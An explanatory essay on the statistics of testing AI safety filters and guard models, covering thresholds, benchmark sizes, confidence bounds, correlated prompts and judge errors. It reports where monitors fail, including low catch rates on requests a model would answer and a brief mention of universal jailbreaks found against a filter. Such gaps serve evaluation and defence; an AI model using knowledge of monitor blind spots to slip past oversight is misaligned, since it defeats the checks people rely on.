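# How Much Testing Evidence Justifies the Claim That a Safety Filter Works

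## Safety filters and what it means to say that one works

A safety filter is a classifier that reads the requests people send to an AI model, or the model's answers, and blocks or reroutes those it flags as dangerous. Developers also call these filters guardrail models, guards or monitors. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but this training works imperfectly, so they add a second, smaller system to catch what the training misses. Filters matter most where a single useful answer could do great damage, as with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks.

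Companies cite tests as proof that their filters work. How much a test proves depends on what "works" means, and people use the word for at least four different claims.

### One request through a filter

A filter can check the request before it reaches the model or the answer after the model produces it. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by a company that tests AI models, calls these input guards and output guards. Blocking a request at the input saves computation because the large model never has to run. An output guard can catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. Some products use only one of the two, and a single classifier can do both jobs.

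A design from the AI company Anthropic, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe in detail, reads the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. Suppose a user asks a question about a virus. As the answer appears, a linear probe produces a running score. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the model computes anyway, so it costs almost nothing and can watch every exchange. If its score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to a slower and more accurate classifier, a small language model that Anthropic trained for the purpose. The system then combines the two scores:

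final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In an example with invented numbers, the probe gives +2 (suspicious) and the classifier gives −3 (looks harmless), for a final score of −0.25. If the threshold for blocking is zero, the answer continues. If the classifier had given −2, the final score would have been +0.2 and the system would have cut the answer off.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for software developers, explains that a refusal carries the stop reason "refusal" and usually names a policy area, such as "bio" or "cyber". A refusal can arrive before the first word or partway through a response. If it arrives partway through, the developer should discard the partial response. Developers can also have the same request sent automatically to another model. For a biology question put to Claude Fable 5, the other model is less capable in biology, according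 to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). OpenAI likewise offers some users a retry with a faster, less capable model.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe in Anthropic's design escalated about 5.5% of exchanges for a second look, and the whole system refused 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. These figures measure the burden on users, but not how many of the 500 refusals were deserved or how many of the 999,500 exchanges that went through were dangerous.

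### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Every verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful item** | catch (true positive) | miss (false negative) |
| **Harmless item** | false alarm (false positive) | correct pass (true negative) |

The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of harmful items. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, or one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless items, and specificity is one minus that rate. Precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful.

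Lowering the threshold makes a filter catch more harmful requests but also flag more harmless ones. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested guards on 344 harmful requests, in wordings that the model behind the guard would answer. When the threshold of gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI guard model, was set so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, it missed 153 of the 344 requests. When it flagged 1.8%, it missed 116. The lower threshold therefore produced 37 fewer misses on this set and 80 more false alarms per 10,000 harmless prompts. Even at a false-alarm rate of 10%, far too high for a consumer product, the four text guards that Karne tested still missed more than a third of these requests on average.

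Where to put the threshold depends on which mistake is worse. Artificial Analysis suggests a more permissive threshold for consumer chat and creative tools, and a more restrictive one for clinical tools and child safety. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks anyway to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. The margin can be wide. A writer for Understanding AI asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model.

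Moving a threshold only trades false alarms for misses, or the reverse, but a better classifier can reduce both. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a family of open guard models, reports that the large version had higher precision than the small one (92.3% vs. 91.8%) and higher recall (92.2% vs. 90.5%). A company that announces fewer false alarms may have improved its filter or just accepted more misses, so readers also need to know how the number of misses changed.

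### Four claims that "it works" can mean

**The population claim** is that the filter misses no more than a stated share of harmful items in a stated population. The population could be last month's harmful requests or the harmful prompts in a public dataset, and a rate measured on one applies to the other only to the extent that the two are similar. A random sample refutes the claim if it contains more misses than that share could plausibly produce, so one miss does not refute a claimed miss rate of 1%. A sample with no misses still allows for a miss rate above zero, up to a bound that gets lower as the sample size increases.

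**The category claim** is that the filter meets a minimum level of performance in every harm category on a list. One category below the minimum refutes it, however good the average. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models on items drawn from safety policies in eight domains and found that the same model could perform very differently across domains. The larger version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 69.8% of the unsafe items in cybersecurity but 7.5% of those in code generation.

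**The attacker claim** is that skilled people trying to get past the filter will fail if they spend no more than a stated amount of effort. Attackers choose their requests deliberately and can reuse any reliable gap they find, so a tiny miss rate on ordinary harmful requests offers limited comfort. One success within the stated effort refutes the claim, so the claim has to specify who the attackers are, what tools they have and what counts as success. Cunningham and colleagues report a case where the result depended on who the attackers were and what they could use. Participants in a bounty program sent 569,000 queries to an earlier version of Anthropic's filter system, and none found a technique that drew near-full answers to all eight target questions. Experts outside the program, with considerable effort and automated tools, did find universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that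 get past the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests.

**The harm claim** is that the deployed system does less harm with the filter than without it. This is presumably what the public cares about, and it is the hardest of the four claims to test. It would be refuted if a comparison of the system with and without the filter showed no reduction in harm. This could happen even if the filter had good recall, because most tests count it as a success when the filter blocks a request that the model would have refused anyway.

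Karne measured how large this effect can be. The study checked which of 647 harmful requests Google's Gemma-4-31B would answer, then ran seven monitors over the requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. All seven caught the refused requests more often than the answered ones. On the version of the requests that Gemma answered most readily, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. That is roughly 80 of the 307 requests Gemma refused anyway, and about 14 of the 340 where a catch would have made a difference.

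Even a harmful answer that gets through may add little to what the user could have found elsewhere. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, separates evaluations of what a model outputs from evaluations of what people can do with the output, and notes that most safety metrics are proxies for risk. So the population claim could be false and the harm claim still true, if any search engine would find everything the filter missed. A filter that misses very little could also fail the harm claim, if those few answers gave users serious help in causing harm.

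### When is a test thorough enough?

Software engineers have studied a version of this problem. In 1972, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Goodenough and Gerhart responded in 1975, in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, with a proof that properly structured tests can show the absence of errors if the test can be shown to be reliable. Their central question was what makes a test adequate. An adequacy criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding when testing is sufficient to support a stated claim.

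Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey from 1997, set out the two properties that Goodenough and Gerhart asked of a criterion:

- *Reliability*: if the program passes one test set that meets the criterion, it passes every test set that meets it.
- *Validity*: for every error in the program, some test set that meets the criterion would reveal it.

Together, validity and reliability give a proof of correctness. If a program has an error, validity means that it fails some adequate test set, and reliability means that it then fails every adequate set. A program that passes any adequate set therefore has no errors.

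By 1976, researchers had recognized that no computable criterion satisfies both requirements, and the field turned to workable approximations, such as running every line of a program at least once. The ideal is at least as remote for safety filters. One possible criterion is to run the guard on a large labelled set of unsafe items. In the data of Kang and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of the unsafe items in cybersecurity and 3.8% of those based on the EU's AI Act, so whether it passes depends on which set the tester picks.

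Formally, a criterion for test thoroughness is a function of the program, its specification and the test set. For a filter, these are the classifier, the policy it should enforce and the test items. The function can return yes or no, which makes it a stopping rule, or a degree between 0 and 1, which becomes a stopping rule once someone sets a minimum. Neither form depends on whether the program passed the tests, so a claim that a filter works needs evidence both that the testing was thorough and that the filter passed.

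In 1986 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker proposed axioms that any sensible criterion should meet. Course notes from the University of Maryland list several, and they are less trivial than they look when applied to filters:

- Testing every possible input is always adequate, but a criterion that always demands this is unacceptable. Nobody can enumerate all the requests a chatbot might receive.
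- Adding tests to an adequate set cannot make it inadequate. A rule that each harm category must supply 5% of the test items breaks this axiom, because extra cybersecurity prompts push the other categories below their quota. A rule that each category needs 300 items does not.
- An empty test set is inadequate. A filter policy may list a category for which the test set holds no items at all, and a good overall score then lends that category no support.

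All this assumes that the tester can recognize a wrong verdict. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a procedure that tells correct behavior from incorrect behavior. They compare real oracles with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general no oracle is both. Where no automatic procedure will do, a person judges the behavior as a last resort.

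The oracle for a safety filter is a judge, either a person or another model, who decides whether an item was harmful. Unlike arithmetic, the oracle for a program that squares numbers, reasonable judges can apply different standards. Artificial Analysis used the labels that came with its datasets. In Anthropic's red-team exercises, where people try to defeat the filter, an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many items on a grading list as an answer from an unprotected model. If that threshold were lowered to a third, some failed attempts would count as successes without any change in the filter.

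### What guard-model benchmarks report

Published comparisons of guard models usually lead with F1, a single score that combines recall and precision:

F1 = 2 × catches / (2 × catches + misses + false alarms)

A perfect guard has an F1 score of 1, or 100 on the scale most papers use. Artificial Analysis tested guards on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets and averaged the three F1 scores with equal weight, so the 450 prompts in the smallest set counted for as much as the 5,083 in the largest. It also reported recall and specificity separately, and it scored only requests, not answers. The larger HaloGuard model has an average F1 of 92.1 and a recall of 92.2%, so it missed about 8 in every 100 harmful test prompts. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guards by their two error rates. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better balanced, missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of harmless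 ones.

Two safety filters with similar F1 scores can differ greatly in how often they flag harmless prompts. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a new AI chip, also tests a filter called Polyglot-DC2-Guard. The filter scored within one F1 point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, the strongest in the comparison, but on a separate set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, it flagged 9.8%, less than half of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B's rate.

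F1 also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the test. A guard might catch 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, it makes 900 catches, 100 misses and 50 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.92. On a million requests of which 100 are harmful, the same guard makes 90 catches, 10 misses and about 50,000 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.004. Recall and specificity stay the same when only the mix changes, so they are more useful than F1 for predicting from a benchmark how a guard will perform in a product. They too will shift if the harmful requests are of a different kind.

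Benchmark figures of this sort are evidence for the population claim, where the population is the prompts in the datasets. They are relevant to the category claim if the testers publish results for each category and each category has enough items. They provide little evidence about the harm claim because they don't measure what the model would have done without the filter. The prompts are also fixed, whereas an attacker would adapt them to the filter. Some benchmarks include prompts that earlier attackers devised, and even those can change the results. *TRACE* reports that PolyGuard-8B's F1 for judging the model's final answers was 29.89 on one family of such prompts.

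## Failure rates that a clean test set can rule out

Suppose a tester draws 299 harmful requests at random from a population and runs them through a safety filter, which blocks them all. A filter that misses one request in a thousand would produce this result about three times in four, while a filter that misses one in twenty would produce it about twice in ten million such tests. The result therefore rules out a miss rate of one in twenty but not one in a thousand.

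### The bound from a clean result

Let p be the miss rate and n the number of items. If the items are independent draws from the population, the filter blocks all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any miss rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The upper bound is therefore the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 299 this comes to just under 1%. When p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this rule of three for doctors in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who read reports of zero complications. A surgeon who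 has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above 3%, but not one of 2%.

The table gives the number of independent harmful items needed to rule out a given miss rate at 95% confidence.

| Miss rate to rule out | Items needed, no misses | Items needed, one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a clean result would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the bound, but that claim also needs a prior probability, meaning a view of the system from before the test.

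The bound is also higher than a best guess. Someone who began by treating every miss rate as equally likely, and then saw 2,995 clean items, would expect a miss rate of about 0.03%, a third of the bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when it is used in a later prediction or decision.

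### Some misses, and several categories

Most real test sets turn up a few misses. The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, extends the same reasoning to them. If the filter missed k of n items, the upper bound is the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would occur 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. When k = 0, the sum reduces to the earlier equation. One miss in 2,995 items raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.16%. The method also gives a lower bound if the 5% error probability is split into 2.5% on each side. For the OpenAI guard that missed 153 of Karne's 344 requests, the two-sided interval is about 39% to 50%.

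The tester has to decide before the test starts how many misses to allow. Suppose a company plans to test 2,995 items, allowing no misses, but sees one and then extends the test to 4,740 items, the size that allows one. Either rule is valid by itself, but using both gives a filter with a true miss rate of 0.1% two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

Testing several harm categories creates a similar problem. Suppose a company runs 299 items in each of ten categories and claims a miss rate below 1% for every category with no misses. If the true miss rate were 1% in all ten, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one category had no misses and the company made a false claim. To keep that chance below 5%, the company can limit the chance of a false claim to 0.5% in each category, which takes 528 items per category, or 5,280 in all, with no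 misses. If the company instead commits in advance to claim nothing unless all ten categories have no misses, 299 items each is enough, because a category with a miss rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of showing none.

### How far a clean result should move belief

A clean result supports a filter only to the extent that a good filter is more likely to produce it than a bad one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, builds on this comparison. The paper deals with the share of test prompts that draw harmful output from a model, but the formulas apply equally to a filter's miss rate. Take two hypotheses, a worrying rate p_u and an acceptable rate p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

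Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of the worrying rate by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test. If Λ₀ is near 1, the test barely changes the odds. Kaur mostly sets p_s at half of p_u because a 50% reduction is the most common claim in safety reports.

With 520 clean prompts, a worrying rate of 0.1% and an acceptable one of 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77. Someone who started at even odds would still give the worrying rate a 43% chance. With 1% against 0.5%, the same 520 prompts give a ratio of 0.07, and the chance falls to about 7%. Turning the formula round gives the number of clean items needed for a chosen shift in the odds:

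| Worrying rate | Odds shift by 2 | Odds shift by 10 | Odds shift by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

These sizes grow in inverse proportion to the rate, so any limit on the size of a test implies a rate below which a clean result can't deliver the required shift. With N the largest feasible number of independent trials, τ the required likelihood ratio and r the ratio of the acceptable rate to the worrying one, the boundary is

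p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

For 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and a shift of only a factor of 2 (τ = 0.5), p_min is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 72,000. For a factor of 10, it is about one in 22,000. Kaur argues that for harms rarer than p_min, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular category, such as chemical or biological weapons, falls below p_min, because nobody has good measurements of those rates.

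Lowering r below 0.5 can cut the required test set sizes by at most half. At r = 0.1, where the acceptable filter fails one-tenth as often as the worrying one, they fall by 44%. Raising r increases the sizes, which grow without limit as the two failure rates approach each other. The value of τ depends on how much harm a wrong release would do, so it should be set as part of the release decision.

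Kaur also compares a clean sheet with a result of exactly one failure. One failure in n trials has the likelihood ratio (1/r) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n−1). At 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 0.1%, this is 1.54, so a single failure moves the odds further than a clean sheet does (0.625 bits of evidence against 0.375, where one bit is a doubling or halving of the odds). The two results carry equal weight at

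p× ≈ ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

This rate is about 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.0007% for 100,000. Above that rate, the clean test result carries more weight than the single failure, and at 1% it carries 1.4 times as much.

That last figure is less reassuring than it sounds. A worrying rate of 1% predicts about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence for the acceptable rate. For a test of this size, a single failure counts against the system but is weaker evidence than a clean result only when the worrying rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. A confirmed failure also settles whether the gap exists, which no clean result can do. That is often the question that matters for the attacker claim, where one reliable gap may be enough.

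### Eight benchmark suites against these standards

Kaur applied the formulas to eight public suites of test prompts. Size is the only property of a suite that affects the calculation. For five of the suites, the table shows the chance that a system with each true failure rate would produce a clean result.

| Suite | Items | Clean at a true rate of 1% | Clean at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
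| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 items needed to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. A clean run on AdvBench gives an upper bound of 0.57% (one in 174), and a clean run on SafetyBench gives 0.14% (one in 701).

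Comparing the failure rates of two systems takes many more test items than bounding the rate of one. Kaur simulated each suite's power, the probability of detecting that one system had half the failure rate of another. When the higher rate was 1%, power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with HarmBench at 18.7% and AdvBench at 22.6%. Reaching the customary 80% at that rate takes about 3,679 prompts per system. When the higher rate was 8%, half of the suites had enough prompts to reach 80%. A company that claims, based on a few hundred prompts, that its new filter halves the miss rate will usually lack the data to show it, even if the claim is true.

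The power figures depend on assumed failure rates. Kaur took 8% and 2.5% from published work, used 0.3% for rarer harms, and treated 1% as typical of frontier models, calling these rates "defensible rather than authoritative". The bounds are more reliable because they use the rate the tester wants to rule out, which a developer can choose without knowing the true rate.

The eight suites also measure different things. Kaur's figure for XSTest counts 250 harmless prompts that test whether a model refuses too much, so a perfect score on them doesn't measure misses. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, and its makers removed items with highly sensitive keywords from the subset in question. Putting both on the same scale as AdvBench shows only what suites of their size could support if they measured misses.

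Nor can any number of items make up for drawing them from a different population than the one the claim is about.

### Near-duplicate prompts

Authors of test sets often write a modest number of templates and then vary the wording. A filter that catches one version will probably catch its siblings, so the tenth version adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

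design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average size of a family of similar items, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. With families of 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. With families of 25 and the same ρ, it is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the number of items.

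If a filter blocks all 3,000 prompts in a test set of 120 families of 25, and the prompts are independent, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.1%. With a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.1, the effective sample is about 880 and the bound rises to 0.34%. Kaur warns that substituting the effective sample size is only a rough guide, because the design effect corrects a variance and not the probability of a clean result. The paper recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the miss rate vary from family to family. For this example the model gives a bound of about 0.2%, twice the bound for independent prompts but well below 0.34%. If ρ were 1, each family would pass or fail as a whole, and the 3,000 prompts would amount to 120 trials with a bound of 2.5%.

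Sampling several answers to the same prompt has the same effect. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced an answer judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such an answer. But Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, and in one of the four cases about half of the samples failed. Users receive individual answers, and the card doesn't give enough information to calculate the failure rate per answer. Across nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none with any measure of the correlation.

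### Tuning and repair

The formula (1 − p)^n also assumes that the developer finished the filter before anyone drew the test items. A filter that had memorized the test set would pass it whatever its miss rate on other inputs. Tuning a filter against the test set causes a milder form of this problem. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a filter, each with a true miss rate of 1%, on the same 299 items and keeps the best. If the versions make unrelated errors, the chance that at least one misses nothing is 64%, compared with 5% for a single version. Real versions resemble each other, which lowers the 64%, but the team can't calculate the correct figure without a record of everything it tried.

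Teams are most tempted to reuse a test set after fixing a miss. Suppose a filter misses one of 2,995 test items, the team retrains it on that kind of request, and the next run is clean. The second run cannot count as 2,995 fresh trials, because the missed item influenced the retraining. The team can honestly report the old filter's result, which is one miss and an upper bound of 0.16% on the failure rate, or it can test the new filter on new items.

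Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that earlier clean test results don't automatically carry over to a repaired version. A fix may introduce a new fault, and in a safety-critical system there is no limit to how much worse that could make things. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires that the testing behind a reliability claim use the same version of the software. Retraining a filter clearly creates a new version. If the only change is a lower classifier threshold, the filter still blocks everything it blocked before, so the old bound on misses remains valid, but the old false-alarm rate no longer applies.

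Repeated repair also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analyze test data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. The system had become more reliable, but each further gain took proportionally more testing.

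### Very low failure rates

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants ran into the limits of testing decades before safety filters existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a typical requirement for flight software, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Such a system has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Repairing bugs as testing finds them would also take too long. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from six programs, extrapolated it to the required level, and estimated that finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

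Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. If an observer starts with no view about the failure rate and then watches a system run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after any clean run, a system has an even chance of failing before it has run for that long again. The same is approximately true of a filter. After 3,000 clean items, the odds are about even that it will miss at least one of the next 3,000 harmful requests from the same population. A service that gets 3,000 such requests a week therefore has about an even chance of a miss in the first week, even though its filter met the 0.1% standard.

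Butler and Finelli noted an exception to the argument for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested much faster. If a system gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. Filters can also be tested quickly. At a tenth of a second per verdict, 3 million clean trials, enough for a bound of one in a million, would take under four days on one machine. The hard part is finding 3 million independent harmful requests and knowing that every label is right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their own argument in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, observed that cheaper computing had shifted the doubt in the same way, from the length of the test to whether the test oracle can be trusted. They also objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit, since what can be shown depends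 on the system, the evidence and the budget.

Multiplying the failure rates of two layers gives their joint failure rate only if the layers fail independently. If the model answers 1% of harmful requests and the filter misses 1%, independence would mean that about one in 10,000 gets through both. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments with separately written versions of a program found much less benefit than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Karne's guards showed a similar dependence, catching a smaller share of the requests that the model would answer than of those it would refuse. The joint rate therefore needs its own test, with as many items as any other claim of one in 10,000.

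### What prior knowledge can add

The usual reply to the infeasibility argument is that evaluators always know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference can combine this earlier evidence with the test results, but it normally requires a prior distribution that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When the test is clean, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, and few people can justify one shape over another.

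Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues develop for self-driving cars, the assessor states a target failure rate ε and a prior confidence θ that the system meets it, along with a lowest achievable rate that makes no difference when the test is clean. Infinitely many prior distributions fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least favorable answer. To test whether the failure rate is below a required bound b, this worst case puts all of θ exactly at the target and everything else just above b, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n clean trials, the confidence that the system meets the bound is at least

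θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Suppose a filter's developers aimed for a miss rate of 0.01% and need 95% confidence that it is below 0.1%. If they can justify 90% prior confidence that they hit the target, they need about 830 test items with no misses. With 75% prior confidence they need about 2,050, and with 50% about 3,270, which is more than the 2,995 required by the classical method. Any reduction from the classical number comes entirely from the prior. Bayesian and classical confidence mean different things, so this compares the amount of testing, not the strength of proof.

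Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90% prior confidence on the record of similar systems, specifically the fraction of those passing the same checks that turned out to meet the target after long use. They add evidence from simulation and from the formal verification of simple subsystems that don't rely on machine learning. Most of this is hard to apply to safety filters, which are themselves products of machine learning in a young field. The guards in the benchmarks of the last section also missed several percent of harmful prompts or far more, which makes 90% prior confidence in a rate of 0.01% hard to defend. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 1993 that an observer who can run only a short test and wants a very strong conclusion must begin by more or less believing it.

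Prior knowledge is more useful when a well-tested system changes a little. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a case where a vehicle moves to a new setting and the assessor has good reason to think it is no more dangerous than the old one. With 80% prior confidence that the vehicle meets the target and 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. More scenarios from the old setting add almost nothing. A developer could make a similar argument for an updated filter, but would need separate evidence that the update made nothing worse.

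Whether a prior is conservative also depends on the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst-case prior for one claim may not be the worst case for another. The same researchers' *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) deals with classifiers whose logs record failures without recording which were misses and which were false alarms. Even cautious use of such data can produce dangerously optimistic claims. For example, a filter's overall error rate could hide a much higher miss rate. A log of 50,000 verdicts with four errors, two of each kind, gives an overall accuracy of 99.992%. If only 1,000 of the items were harmful, the filter missed 0.2% of them, and the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.63%.

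*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that a longer run of clean trials can reduce confidence in a system if the assessor has some doubt that the trials are independent. In one example, the assessor starts with 75% confidence that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and needs to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. As clean trials accumulate, confidence rises, peaks and then falls. If the trials are independent, even a very good system should fail eventually, so its probability of a clean run keeps shrinking. If the trials are perfectly correlated, they amount to a single trial, and a mediocre system is as likely to pass a million of them as one. Past some point, perfect correlation therefore explains the clean run better than a very good system tested independently. The decline disappears if the assessor has some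 confidence that the system has no faults at all, which may be reasonable for a simple reactor trip system but not for a classifier of human language. Salako and Zhao note that such a run could arise in practice because the test cases are too easy or because the oracle, which judges whether each trial passed, misses failures.

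## Errors in the labels that decide what counts as a miss

For the bounds in the last section, we assumed that the judge, whether a person or a model, labels every trial correctly. When misses are rare, even a judge that is right 99% of the time can produce a measured miss rate more than ten times the true one.

### How a judge's errors change the measured rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real misses that it reports. Its specificity is the share of all other trials that it correctly passes. The rate that a tester observes is then

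observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a filter has a true miss rate of 0.1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 100,000 trials, 100 are real misses. The judge labels 90 of them as misses, plus 999 of the other 99,900 trials. The observed miss rate is about 1.1%, and 92% of the labeled misses are false.

People can read all 1,089 reports and throw out the false ones, which leaves 90 misses, close to the true number. Such checks can remove most of a judge's reports. In a study of specification testing, people confirmed only 19 of 312 failures flagged by a machine. The judge also makes fewer false reports if it reads only what the filter let through. If the filter blocked 95,000 of the 100,000 trials, a judge with the same error rates would report 90 real misses and 49 false ones.

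Checking the reported misses does not find real misses that the judge overlooked, which are the main worry after a clean result. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 70%, meaning it reports 70% of real misses, reports none in 3,000 trials. The upper bound on the rate of reported misses is 0.1%, so the bound on the true miss rate is 0.1% / 0.7, or about 0.14%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 4,280 clean trials.

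The tester also has to measure the judge's 70% sensitivity. If the judge flagged 35 of 50 known misses, its sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 55%. With a 2.5% chance of error allowed in each of the two measurements, the bound on the miss rate rises to about 0.22%.

If nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity, a clean result supports no bound. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automated quality check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The check failed none of 100 conversations, though human review found 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model did record a suspected bug in 125, but the pass-or-fail verdict depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules, not on the model's notes. Testers therefore need to measure the sensitivity of the whole procedure that produces the count, not just of the model inside it.

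### Two corrections, and why rare misses defeat them

Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example above, the correction turns 1.089% back into 0.1%, but only because the specificity is known exactly. If the tester believed it was 98.9% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. If the tester estimated it from 1,000 trials without a miss, and the judge falsely reported ten of them as misses, the 95% interval for the false-report rate would be 0.48% to 1.83%. The corrected miss rate could be anything from zero to 0.68%. Measuring the specificity to within 0.05 percentage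 points would take about 150,000 trials with known labels. If the judge reports no misses, the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction becomes unstable as its denominator, which Fiedler calls judge quality, approaches zero. Fiedler also warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another model's. In a case study of biology questions, this made the better of two models look worse, with apparent statistical confidence.

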